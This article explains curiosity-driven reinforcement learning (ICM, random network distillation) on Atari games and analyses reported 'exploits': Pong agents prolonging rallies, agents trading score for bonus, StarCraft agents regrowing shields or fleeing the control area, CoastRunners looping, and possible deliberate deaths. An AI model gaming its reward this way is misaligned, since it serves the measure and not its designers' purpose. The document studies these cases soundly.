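# Random network distillation and the exploits found in curiosity-driven Atari agents

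## Curiosity as a reward: the methods, the games and the meaning of "exploit"

Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning trains a software agent on a reward computed by its own training system, either in place of the task's reward or in addition to it. In most versions, this reward is the error in a neural network's predictions of what the agent will see. Researchers developed the idea largely on old video games, above all those for the Atari 2600 console, because their simulators run fast and the score readily measures how well the agent plays. The two most important methods here are the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), published in 2017 by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, and random network distillation (RND), published in 2018 by a group from OpenAI and the University of Edinburgh. RND rewards errors in imitating a fixed random network instead of errors in predicting the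 next screen.

Some of these agents got further into very hard games than earlier agents had. They also did things nobody had asked for. One prolonged rallies in Pong rather than trying to win, and others shuttled between two rooms or kept going back to objects that could kill them. Whether these behaviors count as exploiting the reward depends on which reward the agent was getting.

### Reward, return and value

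In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The player scores points for each brick the ball destroys and loses a life for each missed ball. The program that plays is the *agent*, and the emulator that runs the game is its *environment*. At every step the agent receives the current screen, picks an action such as left or right, and gets back the next screen and a number, the *reward*. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) sets the reward equal to the change in the game's score. This is also the usual choice in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the software interface used to run the games in the 2013 paper. A reward that the environment supplies, like this one, is *extrinsic*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions given what it has seen, and an *episode*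 is one game, from reset to game over.

Training tries to raise the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones marked down:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ, the *discount factor*, is a number just below 1. At γ = 0.99, a point received 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point, and one received 500 steps from now counts for less than 0.01. A *value function* estimates the return that a policy will collect from a given situation. The algorithm can use it to estimate the return before the game ends, by adding the latest reward to γ times the estimated value of the next screen.

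Game over is the exception. When the environment sends the *end-of-episode signal*, the algorithm of Mnih and colleagues counts the last reward and nothing after it, so the return is *episodic*. An algorithm that ignores the signal also adds the value of the next game's opening screen, which makes the return *non-episodic*. At game over, an agent loses all future reward under an episodic return, but under a non-episodic return it loses only the difference between what it would have earned by playing on and what it will earn by starting again.

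Even in this simple setting, the reward differs slightly from the score. Score sizes vary widely between games, so Mnih and colleagues clipped the rewards during training, turning every gain into +1 and every loss into −1. An agent trained this way gets the same reward for hitting a low-scoring brick as for hitting a high-scoring one.

An agent that has seen only zero rewards has no basis for preferring one policy to another, so these methods don't work until it finds a reward by chance. The standard way to help it find one is to mix in random actions. Mnih and colleagues started with only random actions and reduced their share to a tenth over the first million frames. This is enough in Breakout, where a paddle moving at random sometimes hits the ball. It fails in Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game whose first level has 24 rooms full of ladders, keys and deadly obstacles. *Exploration by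 Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) notes that rewards in this game are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play, and lists six other Atari games with the same problem: Freeway, Gravitar, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. According to OpenAI's October 2018 blog post *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, Montezuma's Revenge was the only game on which the DQN agent got 0% of the average human score, which was about 4,700.

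### Paying for prediction error

The remedy is to pay the agent for something it can find everywhere. In place of the extrinsic reward eₜ, training uses

rₜ = eₜ + iₜ,

where iₜ is an *intrinsic reward*, or curiosity bonus, that should be high in unfamiliar situations and low in familiar ones. In a small world one could simply count visits and pay, say, 1/√n for the nth visit to a state. Game screens defeat plain counting because most exact screens turn up at most once. A prediction error can stand in for the count, since a network usually does worse on inputs unlike those it has trained on.

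The commonest version of this is next-state curiosity, and it runs as follows.

1. The agent sees a screen xₜ (in practice a stack of the last few screens, so that motion shows), takes action aₜ, and reaches the next screen xₜ₊₁.
2. An embedding network φ turns each screen into a shorter list of numbers, its *features*.
3. A second network, the *next-state predictor* or forward dynamics model, takes the current screen and the action and guesses the features of the next screen.
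4. The training system pays the agent the squared distance between the guess and the true features φ(xₜ₊₁).
5. The predictor then trains on the same transition, so that its error there, and with it the pay, falls.
6. Meanwhile an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of this pay.

Suppose φ gives only two numbers. If the predictor outputs (0.2, 0.9) and the correct values are (0.5, 0.5), the bonus is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. After some training on similar moments, the prediction improves to (0.4, 0.6), and the bonus for the same move falls to 0.02.

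Quanta Magazine illustrated this with Super Mario Bros. in a September 2017 article on ICM. Pressing "down" at the start of the game has no effect, so the predictor soon gets the result right every time and the reward disappears. Pressing "up" can produce a short hop, a long jump or occasionally a landing on top of something. These outcomes take much longer to learn to predict, so the agent keeps jumping in the meantime.

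The bonus is high wherever the agent has spent little time, but it is also high wherever the game is complicated, and the formula doesn't distinguish between these cases. The policy also works against the predictor, raising the prediction error that the predictor is trained to lower. As a result, the bonus for seeing a brick break in Breakout changes over the course of training, while the game's score for breaking it stays the same.

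OpenAI noted that a change in the score rewards a next-state agent without extrinsic reward only if the game shows the score on the screen and the change is hard to predict.

### The intrinsic curiosity module

So far φ could be anything, but the choice matters a great deal. The simplest option is to leave the screen as it is and predict pixels. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017), which introduced ICM, illustrates the problem with leaves moving in a breeze. No one can predict where each leaf will be, so the pixel error stays high for ever, and the agent keeps collecting a bonus for looking at a tree that has no bearing on anything it does.

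They sorted whatever can change the agent's view into things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (another driver's car), and things it neither controls nor is affected by (the leaves). Good features should capture the first two and ignore the third. Writing such features by hand for every game is impractical, so ICM learns them through a side task.

The side task is to guess which action the agent took between two successive screens. An *inverse model* takes the screens' features, φ(xₜ) and φ(xₜ₊₁), and outputs a probability for each possible action. The true action is recorded, so training can adjust both the inverse model and the embedding φ to raise that action's probability. The inverse loss measures how far this probability falls short of 1. Leaves don't indicate which button the agent pressed, so encoding them in φ doesn't reduce the inverse loss.

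The *forward model* is a next-state predictor that works inside this feature space. It takes φ(xₜ) and aₜ and produces a guess φ̂(xₜ₊₁). The forward loss and the bonus are the same quantity up to a constant:

forward loss = ½ ‖φ̂(xₜ₊₁) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

iₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(xₜ₊₁) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

with η a positive number that sets the size of the bonus. Pathak and colleagues put everything into a single problem, in which training minimises

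−λ × (expected sum of rewards) + (1 − β) × (inverse loss) + β × (forward loss).

They set β = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, so the inverse loss weighs four times as much as the forward loss. Besides dealing with the leaves, the inverse loss keeps the features from collapsing. Features trained only to be easy to predict could become the same list of numbers for every screen, which would reduce both the forward loss and the bonus to zero. The inverse loss rules this out because a constant list gives no clue to the action.

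The group tested the filter in a maze built on the game Doom. The agent had to find a vest about 270 steps away and received a reward of +1 only on reaching it. An agent without curiosity never learned the task, while the ICM agent reached a perfect score. When the group replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise, ICM still got a perfect score, but a variant that predicted pixels did much worse, though it had managed the task without noise. With the start moved to about 350 steps away, ICM solved the maze in 66% of runs and the pixel variant in none. To check whether any extra reward would have worked, the group also rewarded agents with random numbers instead of curiosity, and none of those agents reached the goal.

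This is good evidence that the features can ignore noise that has nothing to do with the agent, but not that they keep everything they should. Guessing the action trains φ to encode what the agent controls. Pathak and colleagues also wanted the features to include things like the other driver's car, but the training task does not guarantee this, because the car's movements may reveal nothing about the agent's last action. Trevor Darrell, one of the four, conceded to Quanta Magazine that there was "no guarantee it'll always get it right". The argument also does not cover randomness that the agent sets off by its own actions. This is one form of the noisy-TV problem, the attraction of prediction-error agents to things they can never learn to predict.

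### The large-scale study

ICM's first tests covered two games. In August 2018 a larger team that included Pathak and Darrell trained agents in 54 environments with curiosity as the only reward (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*). Forty-eight of the environments were Atari games. The rest were Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong in which curious agents play both sides, two simulated robotics tasks (juggling balls and moving a four-legged "ant"), and two 3D mazes, one with a television in it.

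The agents' reward did not include the game score. In games that display the score, the agents could see it only as part of the screen image. The experimenters recorded it only for evaluation and warned that it is "just a proxy" for exploration, since what earns points may not match what a curious agent seeks.

They also took away the end-of-episode signal, which is less obvious and at least as important. Suppose an agent gets +1 for every step it stays alive and nothing after death. In Breakout that alone produces a high score, because staying alive means hitting the ball. Any positive bonus with an episodic return has some of this character, so an experimenter could easily credit curiosity with a result that the end-of-episode signal had produced. With a non-episodic return, game over becomes one more transition from one screen to another, and the agent has reason to avoid it only if what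 follows is dull. (In a side experiment on five Atari games with sparse rewards, the team did combine the score with curiosity, at a weight of 0.01 on the bonus, and there they put the signal back.)

The remaining choices were meant to keep a changing reward steady enough to learn from. The policy was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that needs little tuning. Most experiments ran 128 copies of a game in parallel. The team divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much its discounted sum varied, so that errors from different games were on a similar scale.

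The main comparison was between four kinds of features. Burda and colleagues wanted features to be *stable* (the target does not shift while the predictor is learning it), *compact* (few numbers, without irrelevant detail) and *sufficient* (nothing important missing). None of the four was certain to have all three properties.

| Features | What the predictor must predict | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
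|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The next screen itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random features | The output of a network frozen at its random starting weights | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Inverse dynamics features | Features learned by guessing the action, as in ICM | No | Yes | Maybe |
| Variational autoencoder | A short code from which another network can rebuild the screen | No | Yes | Yes |

Raw pixels worked badly in every environment. The autoencoder worked but was somewhat unstable, so the team continued with only random and inverse dynamics features. Inverse dynamics features beat random ones in only 55% of the Atari games, which surprised the researchers because a random network has learned nothing about any game. They suggested that fixed features are easier to learn to predict, and that Atari screens are simple enough for a random network to preserve most of the important information.

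Random features are easy to confuse with random network distillation (RND). An agent with random features uses the current screen and action to predict the random network's output on the *next* screen. In RND, the predictor's input is the same screen whose random features it must reproduce, so it does not predict the future.

### Three things called exploits

An exploit, in the broad sense, is behaviour that earns the training reward without doing what the designers wanted or measured. With curious agents, this covers three rather different situations, partly because designers use the curiosity bonus in different ways. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that an intrinsic reward is usually either added to the extrinsic reward or used as the only reward.

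When curiosity is the only reward, an agent may ignore the game's score. The Pong agent that keeps the ball in play, for example, loses no reward by failing to score, because its reward never included points.

Worse, an agent trained on score plus bonus can give up score that it *was* receiving in order to collect more bonus. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, illustrate this with a toy map. The task's own rewards lie along the top, but early in training every location is new and earns a bonus. The agent can therefore raise its total by going down the bottom corridor, and it may settle there. This can happen because the policy that maximises eₜ + λiₜ, where λ is the weight on the bonus, need not maximise eₜ. They found the effect in real games too. Adding the RND bonus to PPO greatly improved results in Montezuma's Revenge and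 greatly worsened them in James Bond. They used one value of λ for all Atari games, so a weight chosen for James Bond might have done less damage, but in a new task nobody knows the right weight beforehand. The danger is greatest when the bonus never fades. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent intrinsic reward may bias trained policies away from optimal ones.

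Other exploits rely on software faults, which are mistakes in the game, the emulator or the code around them. An agent exploits a bug only if it raises the agent's reward and training reinforces the behavior that leads to the bug.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, makes a related distinction between flawed rewards and flawed environments. It gives an example of each from a benchmark of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The designers at one point rewarded agents for damaging enemy shields. Some enemies regrow their shields, so the agents repeatedly let them recover and damaged them again. The game's rules were working as intended, but the reward counted the wrong thing. In other experiments, agents learned to walk out of the area in which the training software controlled them, and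 the game's built-in AI took over and won the battle for them. The reward for winning was reasonable, but the environment was flawed.

The practical test is whether the reward or the environment needs repair. Dharna and colleagues admit that the distinction is fuzzy. The designers fixed the exploit by changing the boundary logic, but if they had instead penalised agents for leaving the area, the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the reward. Still, the division sorts two of the three situations well enough, placing software faults under flawed environments and trading score for bonus under flawed rewards. The curiosity-only agent fits under flawed rewards only if its designers wanted a high score, which someone might deny.

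The argument against calling the Pong agent's behaviour an exploit is that nobody gave it the score or told it to win. It competently maximised the reward it received. No one would accuse a person of cheating at tennis if they had never heard the rules and kept a rally going for pleasure. Dharna and colleagues say much the same of agents that accumulated points in the dungeon game NetHack without making progress, writing that they "were simply maximizing the feedback provided to them".

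In nearly every exploit on record, the agent did what its reward encouraged, so the fact that curiosity-only agents also did this doesn't make their cases special. One well-known agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners kept circling a lagoon, hitting targets as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race, and no one concludes from this that its reward was a good one. An exploit is a mismatch between a reward and its purpose, so whether the curiosity-only cases qualify depends on whether the researchers had a purpose that their reward failed to serve.

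Burda and colleagues had at least two aims, one of which was useful play. They treated the score as relevant when it rose, reporting "surprisingly good performance" and a high degree of alignment between curiosity and the games' own rewards. Their wider goal was to use environments that have no reward function to improve performance on tasks of interest. If rising scores count in favour of curiosity as a means to that goal, then a score that stalls while the agent keeps earning the bonus must count against it.

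The other purpose was exploration itself, and an agent can fail at this even when its score doesn't matter. Dharna and colleagues describe a Pokémon Red agent whose designer wanted it to explore the map. Its first reward was a bonus for screens unlike any it had seen. The agent quickly left the opening room, as hoped, but then stayed in the first town, because the animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing screens that counted as new.

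*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) reaches the same conclusion theoretically, using a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. Inspection tells it whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display blank. Play keeps the display showing random digits and colours, whose probabilities the agent already knows. The inspecting agent learns strictly more, because it could generate the random digits itself with a few coin tosses, while the playing agent cannot tell from any finite period of silence whether the alarm will still ring. Yet if the reward is the surprise of each observation, defined as −log of its predicted probability, every optimal policy chooses play, whatever the discount factor. Next-state curiosity uses a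 closely related reward, since squared error equals −log probability (up to constants) when the prediction is a bell curve of fixed width.

Viteri and colleagues designed their environment to demonstrate this problem, and they compare perfect maximisers rather than trained networks, so their result doesn't establish how often Atari agents fail in this way. It does show that an agent can collect the largest possible bonus and still explore badly, even with no score involved.

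## Pong: keeping the ball in play instead of winning

Pong is a simplified version of table tennis. Each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen and scores a point when the ball gets past the other paddle. The first to 21 points wins. In the single-player version, the game controls the second paddle. The extrinsic reward is +1 for each point won and −1 for each point lost, so the total reward for a game ranges from −21 to +21.

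The built-in opponent is hard to beat by accident because its paddle follows the ball. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) measured a correlation of 0.84 between paddle and ball over ten games of random play. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) estimates that an agent pressing buttons at random wins about 3% of points and needs about 2,200 steps to win one.

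When Burda and colleagues trained curiosity-only agents against the built-in opponent, the games grew longer over time while the score levelled off. They concluded that the agent "maximizes the number of ball bounces, rather than the reward". Two months later, OpenAI made the stronger claim that the agent "tried to prolong the game rather than win".

Burda and colleagues inferred the bounces from the length of the games, but games can also get longer because the players play more points. A game with a final margin of d has 42 − |d| points, which is 21 in a 21–0 game and 41 in a 21–20 game. An agent that improves from losing 21–0 to losing 21–20 therefore nearly doubles the length of its games, even if no rally gets longer.

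If the score stays flat, closer games can't explain the longer play. A fixed margin means a fixed number of points, so longer games must contain longer points. However, the published score curve shows the agents' best return, while the length curve shows a mean, so the typical margin could still have been changing while the best return stayed flat. Even so, closer games can lengthen play by a factor of at most 41/21, or just under two.

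### One network, both paddles

Some of the agent's skill might also have come from the built-in opponent's fixed strategy. To test this, Burda and colleagues made both sides curious. The two players shared a network's early layers, which processed the screen, but each paddle had a separate output. Any point one player won, the other lost, so the score was meaningless and they reported episode length instead. Episodes grew longer over training, until the rallies lasted long enough to trigger a fault in the emulator.

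This experiment is good evidence that curiosity alone can teach a network to return the ball reliably from both ends. Both paddles appear on the same screen, and a bounce off either one could raise the same prediction error. The experiment had no match to win, so The Next Web's *Researchers gave AI curiosity and it played video games all day* (2018) misdescribed it as two bots that gave up the match to see how many volleys they could manage together. For the same reason, the experiment can't show that a curious agent passes up chances to win. Only the games against the built-in opponent provide evidence about that.

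### Why a rally pays

Between bounces the ball travels in a straight line, so the next screen should be easy to predict. A bounce is harder to predict because the ball's new direction depends on exactly where it hits the paddle, and therefore on the agent's latest moves. OpenAI explained the behavior of curious agents in general the same way, saying that they typically find it rewarding to interact with new objects because the outcomes are harder to predict than most of what happens on the screen.

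Each finished point leads to a serve, and the predictor processes at least 21 serves in every complete game. Winning the match also leads to a serve, because the team had removed the end-of-episode signal.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that every bounce pays 1, that the next bounce is always 20 steps away, and that nothing else pays anything. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless rally is worth

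γ²⁰ + γ⁴⁰ + γ⁶⁰ + … = γ²⁰ / (1 − γ²⁰) ≈ 0.818 / 0.182 ≈ 4.5.

Now suppose the agent scores first, and that finishing the point and waiting for the serve take 60 unpaid steps before an equally good rally can begin. The value falls to

γ⁶⁰ × 4.5 ≈ 0.547 × 4.5 ≈ 2.5.

The agent loses about two bounces' worth of reward when it scores. Continuing the rally is still worth more if the agent sometimes misses. If it misses one ball in ten, and each miss also leads to 60 steps without reward, the rally is worth about 3.4 and scoring first about 1.8.

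This calculation assumes that a point earns no intrinsic reward. In the real game, the digits at the top of the screen change when someone scores, and early in training that change may be hard to predict. If it earned a reward of more than about 2, the agent would do better to score. The threshold also drops as the predictor's errors on bounces shrink. Once a bounce earns only 0.1, a reward of just over 0.2 at the end of a point is enough to make scoring the better choice. The calculation therefore shows how prolonging a rally could be the best policy, but whether it was for these agents depends on the prediction errors for bounces, points and serves, which the curves of score and game length don't show.

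### Could it just be better defence?

Good players have long rallies too. *VS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, gives models partial credit in Pong for the number of steps they survive, because many never score a point. On this reading, the curious agent's games grew longer because it learned to return the ball.

For comparison, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two separate networks to play Pong against each other with no curiosity bonus. A player always received −1 for missing the ball, but they varied the reward for scoring from +1, as in ordinary Pong, to −1, which penalized both players equally for a lost ball. After training, they counted events in the game's memory.

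| Reward for scoring | Paddle bounces per point | Wall bounces per paddle bounce | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

Rally length alone doesn't show whether an agent is playing to win. Rallies grew longer during training even between the fully competitive players, and at −0.5, where both players lost reward whenever the ball went out, rallies still lasted only about six bounces per point. The very large averages at the bottom of the table also varied widely (655 ± 543), because only some exchanges reached a stable pattern.

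The flat score is harder to explain by better defence. Let m be the chance that the agent misses a ball coming towards it, and s the chance that the opponent misses the agent's return. When both are small, the agent wins roughly s/(s + m) of the points. At m = 10% and s = 5%, it wins about a third of them and loses the average game by around 10 points. If m falls to 5% and s stays the same, it wins about half the points and the average score rises to roughly even. Better defence on its own should therefore raise the score. For rallies to lengthen while the score stays flat, s must fall along with m, so the opponent must also be missing fewer of the agent's shots.

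The exception is an agent that never gets the ball past the opponent. It loses 21–0 however well it defends, and its games can lengthen indefinitely with no change in score. So it matters where the curve levelled off. A later replication in *Mega-Reward* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a next-state agent can score well above the minimum. Its version of the curiosity-only agent averaged −8.2, equivalent to losing about 21–13.

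The authors' interpretation is therefore more plausible than the objection suggests, but still unproven. Safe shots down the middle would lower both m and s, since they come back at easier angles. A cautious player who cared only about the score might also play this way, and so might a network that had never learned to hit a winning shot. A level score doesn't show whether the agent is giving up points it could have won or doesn't know how to win them.

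### Later agents, with and without the score

Song and colleagues trained agents on 18 Atari games using intrinsic rewards alone, and hid the on-screen score so it couldn't influence them. In Pong, the agents lost on average with every method. Next-state curiosity scored −8.2, a bonus based on visit counts −15.4, and random network distillation −17.4. The group's own method, which rewards the agent for gaining control over more of the screen, did best at −3.3. Its reward rises when the paddle hits the ball, because the ball's path then depends on what the agent did.

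These results replicate the failure to win, but they don't show whether the long rallies recurred, because the comparison reports scores and not game lengths. The next-state agents lost even with the on-screen digits hidden, so the digits probably didn't keep them from winning.

Agents behave differently when they are also rewarded for the score. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) added a bonus for surprising transitions to the ordinary reward and found that it neither improved nor harmed results in Pong. *Dynamic Memory-based Curiosity* (2022) lists scores between 15.3 and 20.6 for three curiosity methods trained on both rewards, against 14.6 for a human player and −20.7 for random play. This may be because the bonus is small compared with the reward for a point. With the invented numbers above and a bonus weight of 0.01, an agent loses about 0.02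 by ending a rally and gains 1 by winning the point.

The curiosity bonus doesn't stop an agent from winning at Pong. The agents that lost had no reward for winning, and Song and colleagues conceded that judging such agents by score may be an ill-defined problem. They noted that if someone reversed the rewards, an agent trained on curiosity alone would probably do worse than a random one. Pong is a clear example because its scoring is symmetrical. If each point went to the player who missed the ball, the curious agent's score would change from −8.2 to +8.2 and the random agent's from −20.7 to +20.7, with no change to the curious agent's training.

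This is a fair defence of the agent, but a weaker one of curiosity as a substitute for the score. The rallies may still be useful practice. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball cut the average number of steps before a winning shot from about 2,200 to about 820. An agent that can already return most balls should likewise need less time to discover how to score once it receives rewards for points.

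### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The most direct way to check Burda and colleagues' inference is to measure the agent's play with Tampuu and colleagues' three statistics, because curiosity should produce a pattern that neither competition nor cooperation does. Tampuu and colleagues' cooperative players sometimes parked both paddles at the top edge and sent the ball straight across, which kept it in play for a very long time. They were also slow to serve, since a new point could only bring them a penalty. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next state should do neither, because a flat, repetitive rally and a motionless screen before a serve are both easy to predict and would soon stop producing reward. If curiosity is behind the long rallies, they should include plenty of angled shots, and in the two-player version the agent should serve promptly.

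Some of this is possible with existing material. Burda and colleagues released gameplay videos of all 54 environments, in which anyone could count bounces, along with the training code and the raw scores behind their main curves. But a video of a finished agent doesn't show how its play changed during training, so estimating m and s over time would take new runs. Those runs could also record the bonus the agent received at each bounce, point and serve, which would replace the invented numbers in the calculation.

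A different reward could test why the agent keeps being rewarded for bounces. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five next-state predictors and reward the agent for the variance among their predictions instead of for their error. When an outcome is random, all five eventually predict its average, so the variance shrinks even though each prediction remains wrong. If long rallies persist under prediction error but fade under disagreement, the agent was probably being rewarded for bounces that its predictor could never learn to predict.

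An experimenter could test whether the trained agent gives up points it could win by restoring a saved position in which the opponent is too far away to return a sharply angled shot, then seeing which shot the agent plays. A better test would show the agent a new and unpredictable screen after every point it wins. If agents avoid scoring because the serve is so familiar, this should make them start winning, whereas an agent that has only learned to defend would first have to learn to attack.

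## Losing lives: when a curious agent avoids death and when it seeks it

When a curious agent loses a point in Pong, it only has to wait briefly for the next serve. In many other Atari games, a player who makes a mistake loses a life, and losing the last one sends the player back to the beginning. Whether a curious agent tries to prevent this depends largely on how the training algorithm counts rewards earned after game over, and on how much of the new game is still unfamiliar to the agent.

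### How the end-of-episode signal leaks the task

Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal from the large-scale study because it can leak information about the task. In Breakout, a reward of +1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough to produce a high score.

The effect comes from cutting the return off at game over. If every step pays a constant c and the agent survives for T more steps, its episodic return is

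c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ).

With a constant bonus of c = 1 per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the episodic return is 9.6 if the agent survives for 10 steps, 63 if it survives for 100, and 100 if it survives forever. A non-episodic return also includes bonuses from later games, so every policy gets 100 and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Real curiosity bonuses vary from step to step, but a squared error is never negative, so under an episodic return they all give some reward for survival alone.

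When rewards are negative, the agent instead does best by ending the game as fast as it can. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a version of this for an ideal agent that knows exactly how its environment works and receives zero reward after death. If its rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided that some other action is worth more than zero. If its rewards are all negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Shifting the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is therefore enough to make a self-preserving agent suicidal, although subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's preferences.

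Burda and colleagues divided their curiosity bonus by a running estimate of its spread, which can't change the bonus's sign. If they had also subtracted the average, dull screens would have earned negative rewards, and an agent with an episodic return would have had a reason to die when it was stuck among them.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate demonstrations, includes a pair of tasks that expose this bias. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. The reward for every step is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards survival does well on the first and badly on the second. *DERAIL* warns that such an algorithm will get misleadingly high scores wherever its bias suits the task, and Breakout is one such task.

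The same problem affects an earlier result with the intrinsic curiosity module. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent in Super Mario Bros. on curiosity alone. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, although it received no reward for doing so. They suggested that an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, which soon stops being surprising, so it has to survive to find anything new. This may be right, but the large-scale study, which Pathak co-wrote, says that earlier experiments without extrinsic reward had neglected the effect of the end-of-episode signal. If the Mario agent's return stopped at death, an agent given a constant reward of +1 per step might have learned to dodge enemies too.

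The control experiment with random rewards doesn't settle this, because Pathak and colleagues ran it in the Doom maze, where an episode ended only when the agent found the vest or ran out of time. If anything, a positive bonus gave the agent a reason to avoid the vest.

### Conflicting reports about deliberate death

Without the end-of-episode signal, Burda and colleagues regarded death as an ordinary transition, worth avoiding only when it leads somewhere dull. They reported that their agents avoided dying in practice, and explained that death returns the agent to the start of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well. In Breakout, for example, a new game brings back the full wall of bricks. They observed this behavior first-hand but didn't report how often the agents died.

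Two press articles about the study gave opposite accounts. The Economist's *A sense of curiosity is helpful for artificial intelligence* (2018) said that "Dying is also boring" and quoted the researchers' explanation. Quartz reported in August 2018 that the researchers had found the agent would sometimes "die on purpose just to see the Game Over screen".

The second account seems to have no first-hand source. The study describes no deliberate deaths, and neither does the blog post OpenAI published two months later, which describes the agents' behavior in Breakout, Pong, Bowling and Super Mario Bros. Quartz didn't name the game. It spoke to Harri Edwards, a co-author of the study, but the only remarks it attributed to Edwards were about the experiment with a television in a maze. Edwards may have described such deaths in the interview, or the reporter may have mistaken the remark about death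 being just another transition for a finding. Without a recording or a death count, the claim rests on a single press report.

It would be possible to check whether an agent died on purpose, because its games should then get shorter as training went on. Burda and colleagues plotted the length of games for eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros., and their gameplay videos may show how individual lives ended. The check would also require knowing what the agent saw when it died. If the software restarts the game as soon as the last life is gone, the agent sees the opening screen again instead of a Game Over screen.

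Random network distillation (RND) provides better evidence that death can earn a bonus. Burda and colleagues plotted the RND bonus over one game of Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent passed through 17 rooms and picked up a torch for the first time. They matched spikes in the bonus to four lost lives, eight narrow escapes from enemies, difficult obstacles, and objects the agent picked up. The large spike at the end came from the torch.

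A spike in the bonus when a life is lost doesn't show that the agent died to get it, since an agent that dies by accident receives the same bonus. Losing a life also didn't necessarily end the episode. Episodes in the RND experiments lasted until the whole game was over, so an agent that lost a spare life kept playing.

The plot suggests that death can remain unfamiliar for a long time. An agent able to cross 17 rooms in a game had presumably died many times in training, yet some deaths still produced a high bonus. This is probably because RND computes its bonus from the whole screen, so a death beside a new obstacle in a new room is a new image, even if the agent has often died in the first room.

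### When dying pays

A single inequality covers all of these cases. Let D be the discounted bonus from the death itself, including any Game Over screen. Let k be the number of steps before the new game starts, V(restart) the value of starting it, and V(on) the value of playing on. Under a non-episodic return, dying pays when

D + γᵏ V(restart) > V(on).

Suppose that γ = 0.99, that a new game starts 20 steps after death and is worth 5, and that playing on is worth 6. The discounted value of the new game is 0.99²⁰ × 5 ≈ 4.1, so dying is better than playing on if D, the bonus from the death screens, is more than about 1.9. If D is 3 early in training, when the death screens are new, dying is worth 7.1. Once D has dropped to 0.5, dying is worth only 4.6, and playing on is better.

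The bonus for a Game Over screen should shrink quickly, because the screen looks much the same each time. If the bonus started at 3 and fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of deaths so far, it would drop below the threshold by the third death and reach 0.5 by the 36th. A neural network learns more slowly than that, but the large-scale study typically ran 128 copies of a game at once, and each Game Over in any copy gave the predictor another example. An agent that kept dying on purpose would also make the bonus shrink faster.

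Quartz's report and the study's could therefore both be true of the same agent at different stages of training. The study describes what the agents had learned to do, which would not rule out a period of deliberate deaths early on. But the agent would have to learn to seek death while the bonus for dying was still high, and an untrained agent dies so often by accident that the bonus might be gone before the policy had changed much.

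Losing a spare life reduces an agent's future reward less than losing the game does. Suppose the agent reappears after 5 steps in almost the same position, which is now worth 5.9 instead of 6 because the agent has one less life. It then gains by dying if D, the bonus for dying, is more than about 0.4. If a curious agent ever gives up lives for a bonus, it will most likely do so while it has lives to spare, and an experimenter who looked only at how games end would miss it.

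Training lowers the other two terms as well. Once the agent has seen most of what it can reach, V(on) may be only 1.2 and V(restart) 1, and then a death bonus of 0.4 is enough. An agent with a next-state predictor can still get that much from an uncertain death. Suppose that near some hazard the next step kills the agent half the time, and nothing on the screen indicates whether it will. The predictor's best guess is halfway between the features of the two possible screens, so its squared error stays at a quarter of the squared distance between them, however long it trains. The agent receives this error as reward whether it lives or dies. It is therefore drawn to places where it might die, whereas a certain death soon gives no reward. RND's predictor does not have to guess, because its input is the screen that actually followed.

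### Risk, restarts and exploration

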